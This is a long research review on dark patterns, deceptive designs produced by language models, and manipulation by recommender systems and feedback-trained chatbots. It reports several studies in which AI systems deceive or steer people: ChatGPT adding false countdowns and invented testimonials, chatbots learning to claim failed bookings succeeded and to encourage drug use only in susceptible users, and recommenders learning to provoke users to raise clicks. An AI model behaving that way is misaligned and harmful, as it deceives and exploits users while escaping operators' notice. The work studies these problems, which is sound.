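The shop experiments changed one thing for everybody and measured the average result. An agent that treats people differently could gain more than that average suggests. Suppose a larger photograph on the checkout screen makes half of shoppers spend $2 more and the other half $2 less. An ordinary trial would find no average effect. An agent that had learned who spends more, and showed the photograph only to them, would earn an extra $1 a visit on average. Roschk and colleagues found wide variation between studies, which suggests there may be many such differences to exploit, though it doesn't show that an agent could predict them for individuals.

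These experiments were also short. The longest shop trial lasted nine weeks and the DISARM conversations ran to ten messages at most, whereas the supermarket's agent had six months to learn and a record of each app user's purchases.

Personal settings are harder to disclose, too. A sign at the entrance can describe the evening's music because everyone hears it, but a sign isn't much use for the late-evening chocolate offer, which most customers never see. A customer who does see the offer can't tell from her screen that others don't. The chain could put an explanation beside the offer, but its log records only that the offer raised spending, not why.

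The wording of a disclosure can itself influence people. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which the message about a default changed behaviour on its own, slightly more than the default did. An agent that wrote the supermarket's signs and kept the versions after which spending rose could end up with a sign that truthfully discloses the music and also increases cheese sales.

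## What dark-pattern studies show about choices people would not endorse

The ticked box sells 27 extra magazines per 100 orders, but the manager can't tell from the sales figures how many of the buyers wanted one. Most experiments on dark patterns share this problem because they count how many people said yes, not how many would still say yes on reflection. A few come closer to measuring that, either by giving people a goal beforehand and testing whether the design defeats it, or by asking people afterwards what they think they agreed to.

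### How the designs work

Suppose a shopper is considering a free trial that turns into a paid monthly subscription. A deceptive page can interfere with her decision at several points.

A dark pattern can hide information. An offer might show the word "free" in large type with an asterisk, and put the monthly price at the bottom in small grey letters. A user could find the price, but nothing prompts her to look for it, so she judges the offer as if it were free.

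A trick question can lead people to accept an offer they have already decided to refuse. In one experiment, researchers asked people whether they would "prefer not to decline" an offer, so refusing it meant answering no. Someone who wants to decline and is skimming the page sees that word and answers yes.

A shopper would normally check a rival's price or sleep on the decision. But when false urgency makes an offer seem to end in 60 seconds, doing either seems to mean losing the deal, so she decides based on what she already knows.

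Pre-selecting an option changes either what happens when a user does nothing or only what the user usually does. In a draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) describe a page that the electronics chain Best Buy showed people who clicked "unsubscribe" in a marketing email. The option to receive all marketing emails was already selected, so anyone who just pressed "submit" stayed on the list.

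Obstruction makes one option harder to choose, even though the user knows what she is choosing. For example, a page offers "Accept and continue" beside "Other options" and puts the way to refuse on a later screen. Some people conclude that they have to accept, and others give up partway through refusing.

Repeated requests spread that burden over time. An app might ask to send notifications, offer only "Yes" and "Not now", and ask again every two weeks until the user agrees. If each request has a 5 percent chance of catching a user tired or careless enough to say yes, about 74 percent of users will agree within a year (1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74). This is pressure rather than trickery, because it can work without deceiving anyone.

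### Selling a plan that few people wanted

Jamie Luguri, a lawyer with a doctorate in psychology, and the law professor Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on large samples that matched the American adult population. In the final version of their paper, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), they call their results the first public evidence of how well such designs work. The details below come from Strahilevitz's slides of the same name.

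In the first experiment, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then pretended to calculate a "privacy propensity score" and told all participants that they had a heightened concern about privacy. The researchers also said they had identified participants from details such as their phone numbers and had signed them up for an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee. Participants learned only at the end that the plan was fictitious.

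The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild condition, "Accept and continue (recommended)" was already selected, and the alternative was "Other options". To decline, people had to choose "Other options" and then pick the statement "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history".

The aggressive condition began with the same two screens. People who still refused saw up to three more screens of text with ten-second timers, then a final prompt where "Yes" confirmed the refusal and "No, cancel" signed them up.

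| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Left the survey | – | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Mood, from 1 to 7 (higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Felt free to refuse (7 is perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because the 42 percent figure leaves out people who quit the survey partway. Someone who quits after the fourth attempt to sell her a plan presumably doesn't want the plan.

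The mild designs more than doubled acceptance and annoyed almost no one. The aggressive designs caused a backlash, but only among people who declined the plan. Those who accepted felt no worse than people who accepted it on the plain screen. A company using these designs would therefore hear complaints mostly from people who had declined.

Less educated participants were more likely to accept in both dark-pattern conditions, but not in the control group. After adjusting for income and other characteristics, the difference remained significant only for the mild dark patterns.

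A second experiment, with 3,777 people, showed each of them between zero and three dark patterns. It included some new ones, such as a claim that only three trial memberships were left. The overall effects were a good deal weaker this time:

| Education | Accepted, no dark pattern | Accepted, dark patterns |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 17.8% | 22.0% |

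The designs again had the most effect on the least educated group, though this group still accepted the plan less often than graduates did. It was "more vulnerable" only in how much the designs changed its acceptance rate.

Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the price. At $8.99 a month, 19.8 percent accepted, and at $38.99 a month, 17.3 percent did, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may have weighed the offer and still accepted the higher price about as often, because the first month was free and 73.7 percent of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. People who expect to cancel have little reason to care about the price. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would really have cancelled, and if he is right, many would have kept paying for something they had meant to drop.

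The clearest result came from the trick question, which half the participants saw after making their choice. A third of them (33.4 percent) accepted the plan by answering yes, but only half of that third said they had accepted it when the experimenters asked. About one in six of those who saw the question had therefore signed up without knowing it. We don't need a theory of considered judgment to conclude that these people didn't endorse the choice, because they didn't think they had made it.

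### People who were trying to protect themselves

The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how Matthew Kugler, Strahilevitz and two colleagues tested a defense companies might offer, that customers who care about a decision will read the screen properly. More than 1,700 people signed up for a mock streaming service, supposedly to try it before launch, and made six privacy choices along the way. Half were told to choose as they normally would, and the other half were told to protect their privacy as much as possible.

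Some participants saw plain screens, while others saw screens that nagged them to reconsider, made important facts less prominent, preselected the less private option or required extra clicks to refuse. These designs led people to give up more privacy in both halves of the experiment and across income, age and education groups.

The half with instructions matters most here. Someone who normally shares her data may not mind doing so, and a design that gets her to share a little more may not be working against her. But someone told to refuse everything who agrees to personalized advertisements has made a mistake. Strahilevitz says this happened to "a large segment of the population". The result may exaggerate how often determined people fail, because an experimenter's instruction is a weaker motive than real fear of, say, a violent former partner. It does show that people can know what they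 want and still fail to choose it.

### How common the designs are

In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and six co-authors used partly automated software to search about 11,000 popular shopping websites. They found dark patterns on 11.1 percent of the sites, and more often on the most popular ones. They also found companies selling deceptive tools to online shops, including a plug-in whose seller advertised that it would "create fake orders of the selected products", so that visitors would see notices of purchases nobody had made.

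Luguri and Strahilevitz point out that the 11 percent figure is probably too low, because the search left out designs that software struggles to recognize, including nagging and manipulative visual styling. A later study of 240 popular mobile apps found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of them. Part of that difference must come from what each team counted. The term has no settled definition, so *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) drew its account from legislation and 20 papers in fields from interface design to law.

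### Deceptive designs from language models

Language models learned to build shop pages largely from existing ones, including those with dark patterns. To see what the models would reproduce, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, had 20 people use ChatGPT to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Participants then asked ChatGPT twice for better results, with neutral requests such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". Krauß and colleagues excluded anyone who mentioned buttons or colours, asked for emphasis or used words such as "force", so that the design ideas would come from the model.

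Six of the 20 first versions contained deceptive designs. After the two requests, all 20 did, with an average of five each. The most common included unexplained discounts, customer testimonials and limited-time messages. ChatGPT wrote to one participant that a countdown would create "a fear of missing out". Its only real warning was that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions", which concerns the shop's reputation.

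The participants were a weak safeguard against the tricks. Seventeen of the 20 were satisfied with their page, and only four objected to the tricks when asked directly about the page's morality.

The shop didn't exist, so any reviews on its page had to be invented, and a real owner might replace them before publishing. In one conversation, ChatGPT suggested replacing them. Krauß and colleagues also counted milder designs as deceptive, such as listing the shop's own shoe first. They then gave the prompts from five of the conversations to other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six deceptive designs per page and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two, though Gemini sometimes described changes without making them.

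Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, tested the effect of the stated goal on a much larger set. They had four models write a total of 1,080 pieces of code for 15 parts of a shopping site, such as a deal banner, a cart and a cancellation form. A third of the prompts gave no goal, a third gave business goals such as "Maximize sales and revenue", and a third gave rules of good usability. Trained annotators then looked for deceptive designs.

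| Prompt or model | Pieces with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No goal | 52.5% |
| Business goals | 68.3% |
| Usability rules | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% |

Whether a page contained a deceptive design depended more on the kind of page than on the model. Every deal banner contained one, as did 82 percent of the cancellation forms but only 6 percent of the search panels. The worst cancellation forms let members pause their membership but not cancel it.

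The absolute rates are hard to take at face value. More than a fifth of the deceptive elements were colours meant to stir emotion, such as red on a button, which many people wouldn't call deceptive. A sign-up form could also fail for lacking a privacy policy that a complete website would have put elsewhere. And the prompt told the models to make each piece closely resemble a real shopping site, which is close to asking them to copy common practice.

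The rise of 16 percentage points with business goals is better evidence, because the same standards applied to every prompt. Lowering the rate was harder. On a subset of the tasks, it fell from 54 to 49 percent with a plain instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs, and to 39 percent with twelve rules about welfare, consent and autonomy. With 72 pieces per prompt, Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out that these differences were due to chance.

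Chen and colleagues also conclude that human designers use visual tricks more sparingly than language models do. They compare the generated code, where such tricks made up 63 percent of the dark patterns, with the crawl by Mathur's team, where they made up under 6 percent. But the crawl was poor at detecting visual tricks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often people use them.

A language model can also mislead users in conversation, without building a page. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) sorts the ways this can happen into five categories. Examples include exaggerated praise, unprompted questions about a user's private life, and speaking with a doctor's or lawyer's authority. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, used 660 prompts to test for an overlapping set of behaviours. On average, 14 models showed the behaviour being tested in 48 percent of conversations, ranging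 from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common behaviour was changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it, at 79 percent, and the least common was telling users what they wanted to hear, at 13 percent.

Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke each fault, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, isn't a dark pattern in the usual sense, since the user has asked for the content. Leaving it out changes the average only slightly, to 47 percent.

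All these models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but deceptive designs will probably still arise in the same way. The models in the shop studies had seen no sales figures, so they were imitating what shops do to increase sales, not discovering what worked on customers. If the supermarket's agent were a language model, it might put up a countdown on its first day and use its sales data only to decide whether to keep it.

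### Signs that a choice was unwanted

An operator can look for several signs that people would reject a choice on reflection, and each can point the wrong way.

Comparing a design with a neutral screen shows how many people's choices the design changed, but not whether they mind. The comparison also requires a screen that is actually neutral. Even the 11 percent who accepted the identity-theft plan on the plain screen had just been told that an algorithm had rated them as especially worried about privacy.

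Complaints mostly measure annoyance, and the people whom the aggressive designs annoyed were those who declined the offer. In the second experiment, participants who saw the offer with its price in small grey type were in a better mood than those who saw the ordinary version, apparently because they thought it was free.

Cancellations are ambiguous evidence of whether people endorse their choice to subscribe. Someone who cancels after a free month may have got what she wanted. People who never cancel may love the service, but they may also have forgotten it or found it hard to leave, for example because their gym accepts cancellations only by phone on weekday mornings. Companies that obstruct cancellation therefore make their customers look more loyal than they are.

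Regret seems closest to what matters, but people can't regret a purchase they don't know about, and they regret some choices that nobody influenced, such as seeing a dull film. A design can also affect the judgment meant to test it. In the advance-directive experiment by Loewenstein's team, the defaults still affected people's judgments after they learned about them. If the shop asks a customer whether she is happy with her magazine, she may say yes partly because she already owns it.

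When people's beliefs about what they chose don't match what they actually chose, that is the hardest sign to explain away that they would not endorse the choice. But this mismatch reveals only misunderstandings. It doesn't reveal cases where people were worn down, such as a parent who buys a phone after his child's fortieth request, because they know what they chose.

The shop could learn more by combining signs. It could show every buyer of the magazine the $2 charge and ask whether they want to keep the magazine or get a refund, with neither answer preselected and each taking one tap. Some people who chose the magazine deliberately will also take the refund, so the shop needs to compare answers from buyers who saw each version of the checkout screen.

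Suppose 10 percent of the 3 buyers per 100 orders ask for a refund when the box starts empty, and 60 percent of the 30 buyers do when it starts ticked. Refunds per 100 orders would rise from 0.3 to 18. The 27 extra buyers would account for about 17.7 of those refunds, so roughly two thirds of them didn't want the magazine once they had noticed it. The true share could be higher, because some people will keep a magazine they don't want out of politeness or to avoid the hassle.

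### Whether a strong effect is evidence of manipulation

In their 2019 draft, Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that the law treat a dark pattern as unlawful, without further inquiry, if it more than doubles acceptance compared with a neutral design. Their reasoning is that above this threshold, any particular customer who accepted more likely than not did so because of the design. Let *a* be the share who accept on the neutral screen and *b* the share who accept with the dark pattern. If the pattern deters nobody who would have accepted the neutral design, then (*b* − *a*)/*b* of those who accepted did so because of it, and this fraction exceeds one half exactly when *b* is more than twice *a*. For the identity-theft plan, counting drop-outs as refusals, the fraction is 56 percent in the mild condition and 70 percent in the aggressive one.

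Whether a design passes under this threshold depends on the initial acceptance rate. A design that raises acceptance from 40 to 79 percent passes, though it changes the decisions of 39 people in 100, while one that raises it from 1 to 2.1 percent fails, though it changes the decision of only about one. The result also depends on the audience. In the second experiment, the dark patterns multiplied acceptance by about 2.5 among people with a high school education or less but by only about 1.2 among graduates, so the same screens could be lawful on one website and unlawful on another. Luguri and Strahilevitz acknowledge that the rule would miss some bad designs, and they would add a second test that weighs several considerations.

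It could also catch good ones. Suppose an employer's pension form starts with enrolment selected, says so in its first line, states the monthly cost and lets staff opt out with one tick. Enrolment rises from 40 to 90 percent. More than half of the members are now there because of the default, but if nearly all of them choose to stay after seeing the figures a year later, they seem to have little to complain about. Or suppose the gym replaces its phone line with a clear "cancel" button and cancellations go up fivefold; nobody would say the button manipulates people into leaving.

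Luguri and Strahilevitz could answer that their rule applies only to dark patterns, and an honest pension form isn't one. But someone would have to decide whether a design is a dark pattern before applying the rule, and that question is most of what the rule was supposed to settle.

A strong effect does show that many people's choices depend on the design and not only on the offer. This is more suspicious when people refuse the plain offer because they don't want it than when they are putting off something they do want. Nearly nine in ten people turned down the identity-theft plan on the plain screen, and there is little evidence that they were putting it off, whereas people who don't join a pension often have been.

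Strahilevitz has since suggested comparing how a design treats the two answers, a test that doesn't require measuring an effect. If people who decline see an "Are you sure?" screen, people who accept should see one too. The gym fails this test because joining takes one tap and leaving takes a phone call. The pension form also treats the two answers differently, but Strahilevitz would let designers obstruct an option that few people would prefer. An employer that relies on this exception has to find out what its staff would prefer, and the enrolment figures don't show that.

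## What recommender research shows about influence nobody intended

Someone at Best Buy presumably decided to preselect the option that kept people on its mailing list, but nobody at the supermarket decided to offer chocolate to customers who had gone weeks without sweets. The agent tried the offer and kept it because spending rose. The more often this happens, the weaker definitions of manipulation that require intent will look. Recommender systems are the best place to look for evidence, because for years they have chosen what billions of people see, largely by predicting what will get clicks and viewing time.

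### Four things to measure

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) study manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They find that definitions of manipulation draw on four conditions: the system has an incentive to influence people, it intends to, the influence is covert, and the influence is harmful. They mostly leave open which of these a definition should require, and ask how to measure each one.

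A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Even without such an incentive, a language model can pick up manipulative language from the novels in its training text, which nobody would discover by reading its objective. A system that does have the incentive may never learn how to influence people if it has too little data or training.

Intent is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if it reasons or plans about how that effect will serve its objective. This definition excludes whatever the system does by chance and makes no claim about machine minds. An agent that tries a false countdown at random hasn't shown intent, even if the countdown is covert, harmful and profitable, but one that keeps returning to false countdowns is a better candidate. Few systems have a plan that anyone can read, so one proposal is to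 change how a system's actions affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose a feed shows enraging posts, and engineers retrain it on simulated users who come back more often after calm ones. If it switches to calm posts, it was probably showing the enraging ones for their effect on users.

Asking people whether they know what a system is doing to them is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and even the system's engineers may not know the answer. A rough substitute is to test how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, an influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Neither category fits pestering, as when a parent buys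 a phone after a child's fortieth request.

Measuring harm requires knowing how people would have fared without the system. Their earlier beliefs and tastes are a poor baseline, because people change anyway and a good news feed is supposed to change what its readers believe. A better baseline would be an estimate of how their preferences would have drifted without the recommender, but "without" could mean a chronological feed, a random one, a rival's app or no app at all. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad. Software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster changes their beliefs on purpose, and most parents would welcome that.

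Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly. Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and a platform could later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But their approval may be a result of the change.

The incentive and covertness are fairly clear in the chocolate offer. The offer raises the spending that the agent's reward measures, and customers can't see why they received it. The sales log doesn't show what the agent intended or whether the offer harmed customers.

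### The path through the person

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's choices can affect its reward. It has one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for facts about the world and a third for rewards. An arrow between two nodes means that the first affects the second. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew such a diagram for a recommender. A simplified version covering two days has two paths from today's item to a reward:

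- today's item → today's click → reward
- today's item → the person's interests tomorrow → tomorrow's click → reward

Designers want the system to raise its reward by finding things the person already likes. If changing the person's interests would also raise the reward, the system has an incentive to change them.

The person's interests need their own node because clicks don't fully reveal them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records for the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

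Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender increases its reward by changing a person's interests. A recommender can learn to tamper if its recommendations affect people's later interests and those changes increase its reward. It actually tampers only if its trained policy differs somewhere from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later interests.

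This comparison separates two explanations of the chocolate offer. Customers may already crave chocolate at nine in the evening, and the offer lets them act on the craving with one tap. Or the offer may be profitable only because one bar restarts a habit, and they buy more sweets for weeks afterwards. If tonight's bar had no effect on next month's cravings, the agent would still make the offer under the first explanation but would drop it under the second.

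A small example shows how the objective matters. Suppose a reader clicks on 30 percent of the left-wing articles she sees and 10 percent of the right-wing ones, but a right-wing article annoys her so much that the next day she clicks on 55 percent of the left-wing ones.

| Day one | Day two | Expected clicks on day one | Expected clicks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing article | Left-wing article | 0.30 | 0.60 |
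| Right-wing article | Left-wing article | 0.10 | 0.65 |

A system that maximizes each day's clicks separately shows the user a left-wing article on both days. If it instead maximizes total clicks over both days, it annoys her on day one, because it gains more clicks on day two than it loses on day one.

Longer horizons make much smaller influences worthwhile. If annoying the reader on the first day permanently raises her click rate by *d*, the system loses 0.20 clicks that day and gains *d* on each later day. Over *n* days, it gains more clicks than it loses when *d*(*n* − 1) is greater than 0.20. Over two days, the increase has to exceed 20 percentage points. Over 30 days, 0.7 points is enough, a change that neither the reader nor anyone watching her would notice.

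Platforms have considered rewarding long-term results partly to reduce clickbait, since people who keep opening disappointing articles may eventually leave. But Carroll and colleagues point out that counting next month's visits also gives the system an incentive to make people dependent. A short-term objective doesn't rule out long-term influence, because engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems. If they keep the versions that earn the most over time, their testing may select for such influence.

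### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to get more clicks by changing its users' preferences. Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political articles in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each one. The five users ranged from strong left to strong right. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rose. The recommender's only data were its own recommendations and the resulting clicks. It used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

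The recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the users' leanings. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. For the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists what they already liked, because provoking them didn't work. It followed the same strategy with users who were not part of its training.

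So an ordinary learning method can learn to earn more reward by changing the person, where that is possible. The simulation can't show that it is possible with real readers, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the provocation effect into it. Tampering also earned only slightly more than a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. An operator might therefore lose little by avoiding tampering, but the recommender settled on it each time the researchers retrained it.

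A system can do harm even when it can't gain from changing anyone's future. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They began with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely.

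Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in every setting tested. In one, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York. In another setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who said they were tempted by it, because those users approved of such replies.

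Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behavior, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users approving of such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sound advice. The descriptions usually implied that such users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the chatbot also targeted them when the descriptions implied neither.

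Susceptible users can matter a great deal even when they make up only 2 percent of all users. Suppose they approve of encouragement 90 percent of the time and of sound advice 30 percent of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 20 percent of the time and of sound advice 80 percent of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.0% |
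| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 80.2% |

A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would give sound advice, because nearly everyone would disapprove of encouragement. Once personalization lets it tell users apart, it can raise its approval by targeting a group of any size, though a small group may take longer to find. An operator watching average approval would see a rise of about one point, which looks like a modest improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users from the original model.

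Filtering the training data only partly worked. When a second language model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. They approved of bad advice because Williams and colleagues instructed them to, so the results depend on whether some real people would do the same. A few probably would. Williams and colleagues also cite a study of real people by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings led language models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

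### Steering real people in the laboratory

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained software to steer people. They first fitted a neural network to records of people doing a simple task, until it could predict their next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, against this network, and finally tested the adversary on human participants.

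In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face when their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It tried to get people to choose a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target square 70 percent of the time.

The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It placed them on the target square when the person was likely to choose that square, and on the other square when the person was likely to choose the target. Participants therefore missed many of the rewards on the other square. Every face they saw was accurate, but the pattern gave them reason to think that the target square was rewarded more often. On Noggle's theory, they ended up with a faulty mental state.

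In another task, people had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. An adversary that changed only the order of the shapes raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7. In a third task, people invested money with the adversary, which could return any amount. When it was rewarded for earning as much as possible, it began by returning a lot, which built trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. When Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded it for dividing the total earnings evenly, it learned to do that too.

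This is stronger evidence of an ability to steer people than any simulation, because the choices were real and the adversary learned its tactics from records of ordinary behaviour, without being given a theory of human weakness. But Dezfouli and colleagues chose steering as the goal, so the experiments don't show that a system given another goal, such as higher sales, would learn to steer people. The tasks were also far simpler than shopping or reading the news. CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him calling the research "theoretical", though with potentially "staggering" implications.

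The adversary also needed a good model of people. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of such a model got the artificial person to choose the target square only 58 percent of the time. A retailer with years of purchase histories has far more data to build one than Dezfouli and colleagues, who used records from 484 people for this task.

Real people also differ in how easy they are to steer, as Williams and colleagues assumed. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed two tasks like those with the squares and the shapes. A feature of people's choices before any steering began correlated with their susceptibility at 0.60 in absolute value, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people. About 36 percent of participants resisted. An operator with similar records might therefore predict whom to target, although a laboratory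 task is weak evidence of who will give in to temptations such as chocolate.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied a deployed system, Twitter's feed, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's usual feed, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all of these in random order, which hid Twitter's ranking.

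Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile towards the other political side by 0.24. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. The feed's tweets also left people feeling slightly worse about the other side.

Users said they wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this feed, so engagement ranking increased use while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less. The gap for political tweets was small, and it is based on what people said right after reading each tweet, which is a fair but imperfect approximation of their considered judgment.

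Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility in the feed towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side hardly changed. So a feed that gives people what they say they want may reinforce the views they hold. The experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show whether a larger supply would have included civil tweets from the other side that people were happy to read.

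This study measured a single moment, so it doesn't show that Twitter changed anyone's preferences. Its results fit a simpler explanation, that anger attracts attention and the ranking algorithm learned to promote angry posts. Milli and colleagues mention that later research similarly corrected the belief that YouTube's recommendations led people to extreme videos. That research found that many viewers of extreme channels arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites.

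### Experiments that change the feed

Researchers have to alter a feed and follow its users to find out whether it changes them. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of the usual ones. This changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

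Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong test of its influence, because any changes it had already made in people might last. In 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who kept the same feed.

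| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity.

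Gauthier and colleagues think the effects last because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, some users began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was off. In terms of the causal diagram, the list of accounts is a lasting part of the person's state. Today's posts can change it, and it affects what the person sees tomorrow. Another explanation is that the people who began on the chronological feed were unusual. X shows the algorithmic feed by default, so they made up only a quarter of participants, and they may have reacted to the algorithmic feed differently from other users.

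Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried to steer people the other way by using a browser extension to change the order or content of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

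On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but it would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in recent decades. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, so if these were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant about 40 percent of the time. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points, which makes the result more believable.

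The alternative rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. So a platform can make its feed less polarizing without losing much use, but the feed won't necessarily be more pleasant. Whether the new rankings were an improvement depends on the value judgments that make harm hard to measure. Most people would welcome less hostility between political parties, but participants didn't know which ranking they had, and Stray's team designed four of the five alternatives to change how participants felt.

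### Learned strategy or existing impulse

The experiment on X shows that a deployed feed can change people's views and habits, but not that the feed promotes posts because of how they change people. The algorithm may have shown activists' posts simply because users tended to engage with them, with the new follows as a side effect. Switching the algorithm on did increase engagement, and changing people might have helped raise it, but nobody has shown that this explains the ranking. The company may also have favoured some content deliberately. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when Twitter introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation.

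Carroll and colleagues also mention that several platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait by hand, which suggests that their ranking systems had learned to promote them. But a system that only serves existing impulses would likely learn to promote them too.

The test Kasirzadeh and Evans define would settle the question, but it requires retraining the recommender in a world where its recommendations don't affect people's later interests. Only the platform could attempt this, and it would need a realistic simulation of its users. Platforms keep most of their systems secret, partly to stop people from gaming them, and a finding of manipulation would damage their reputation.

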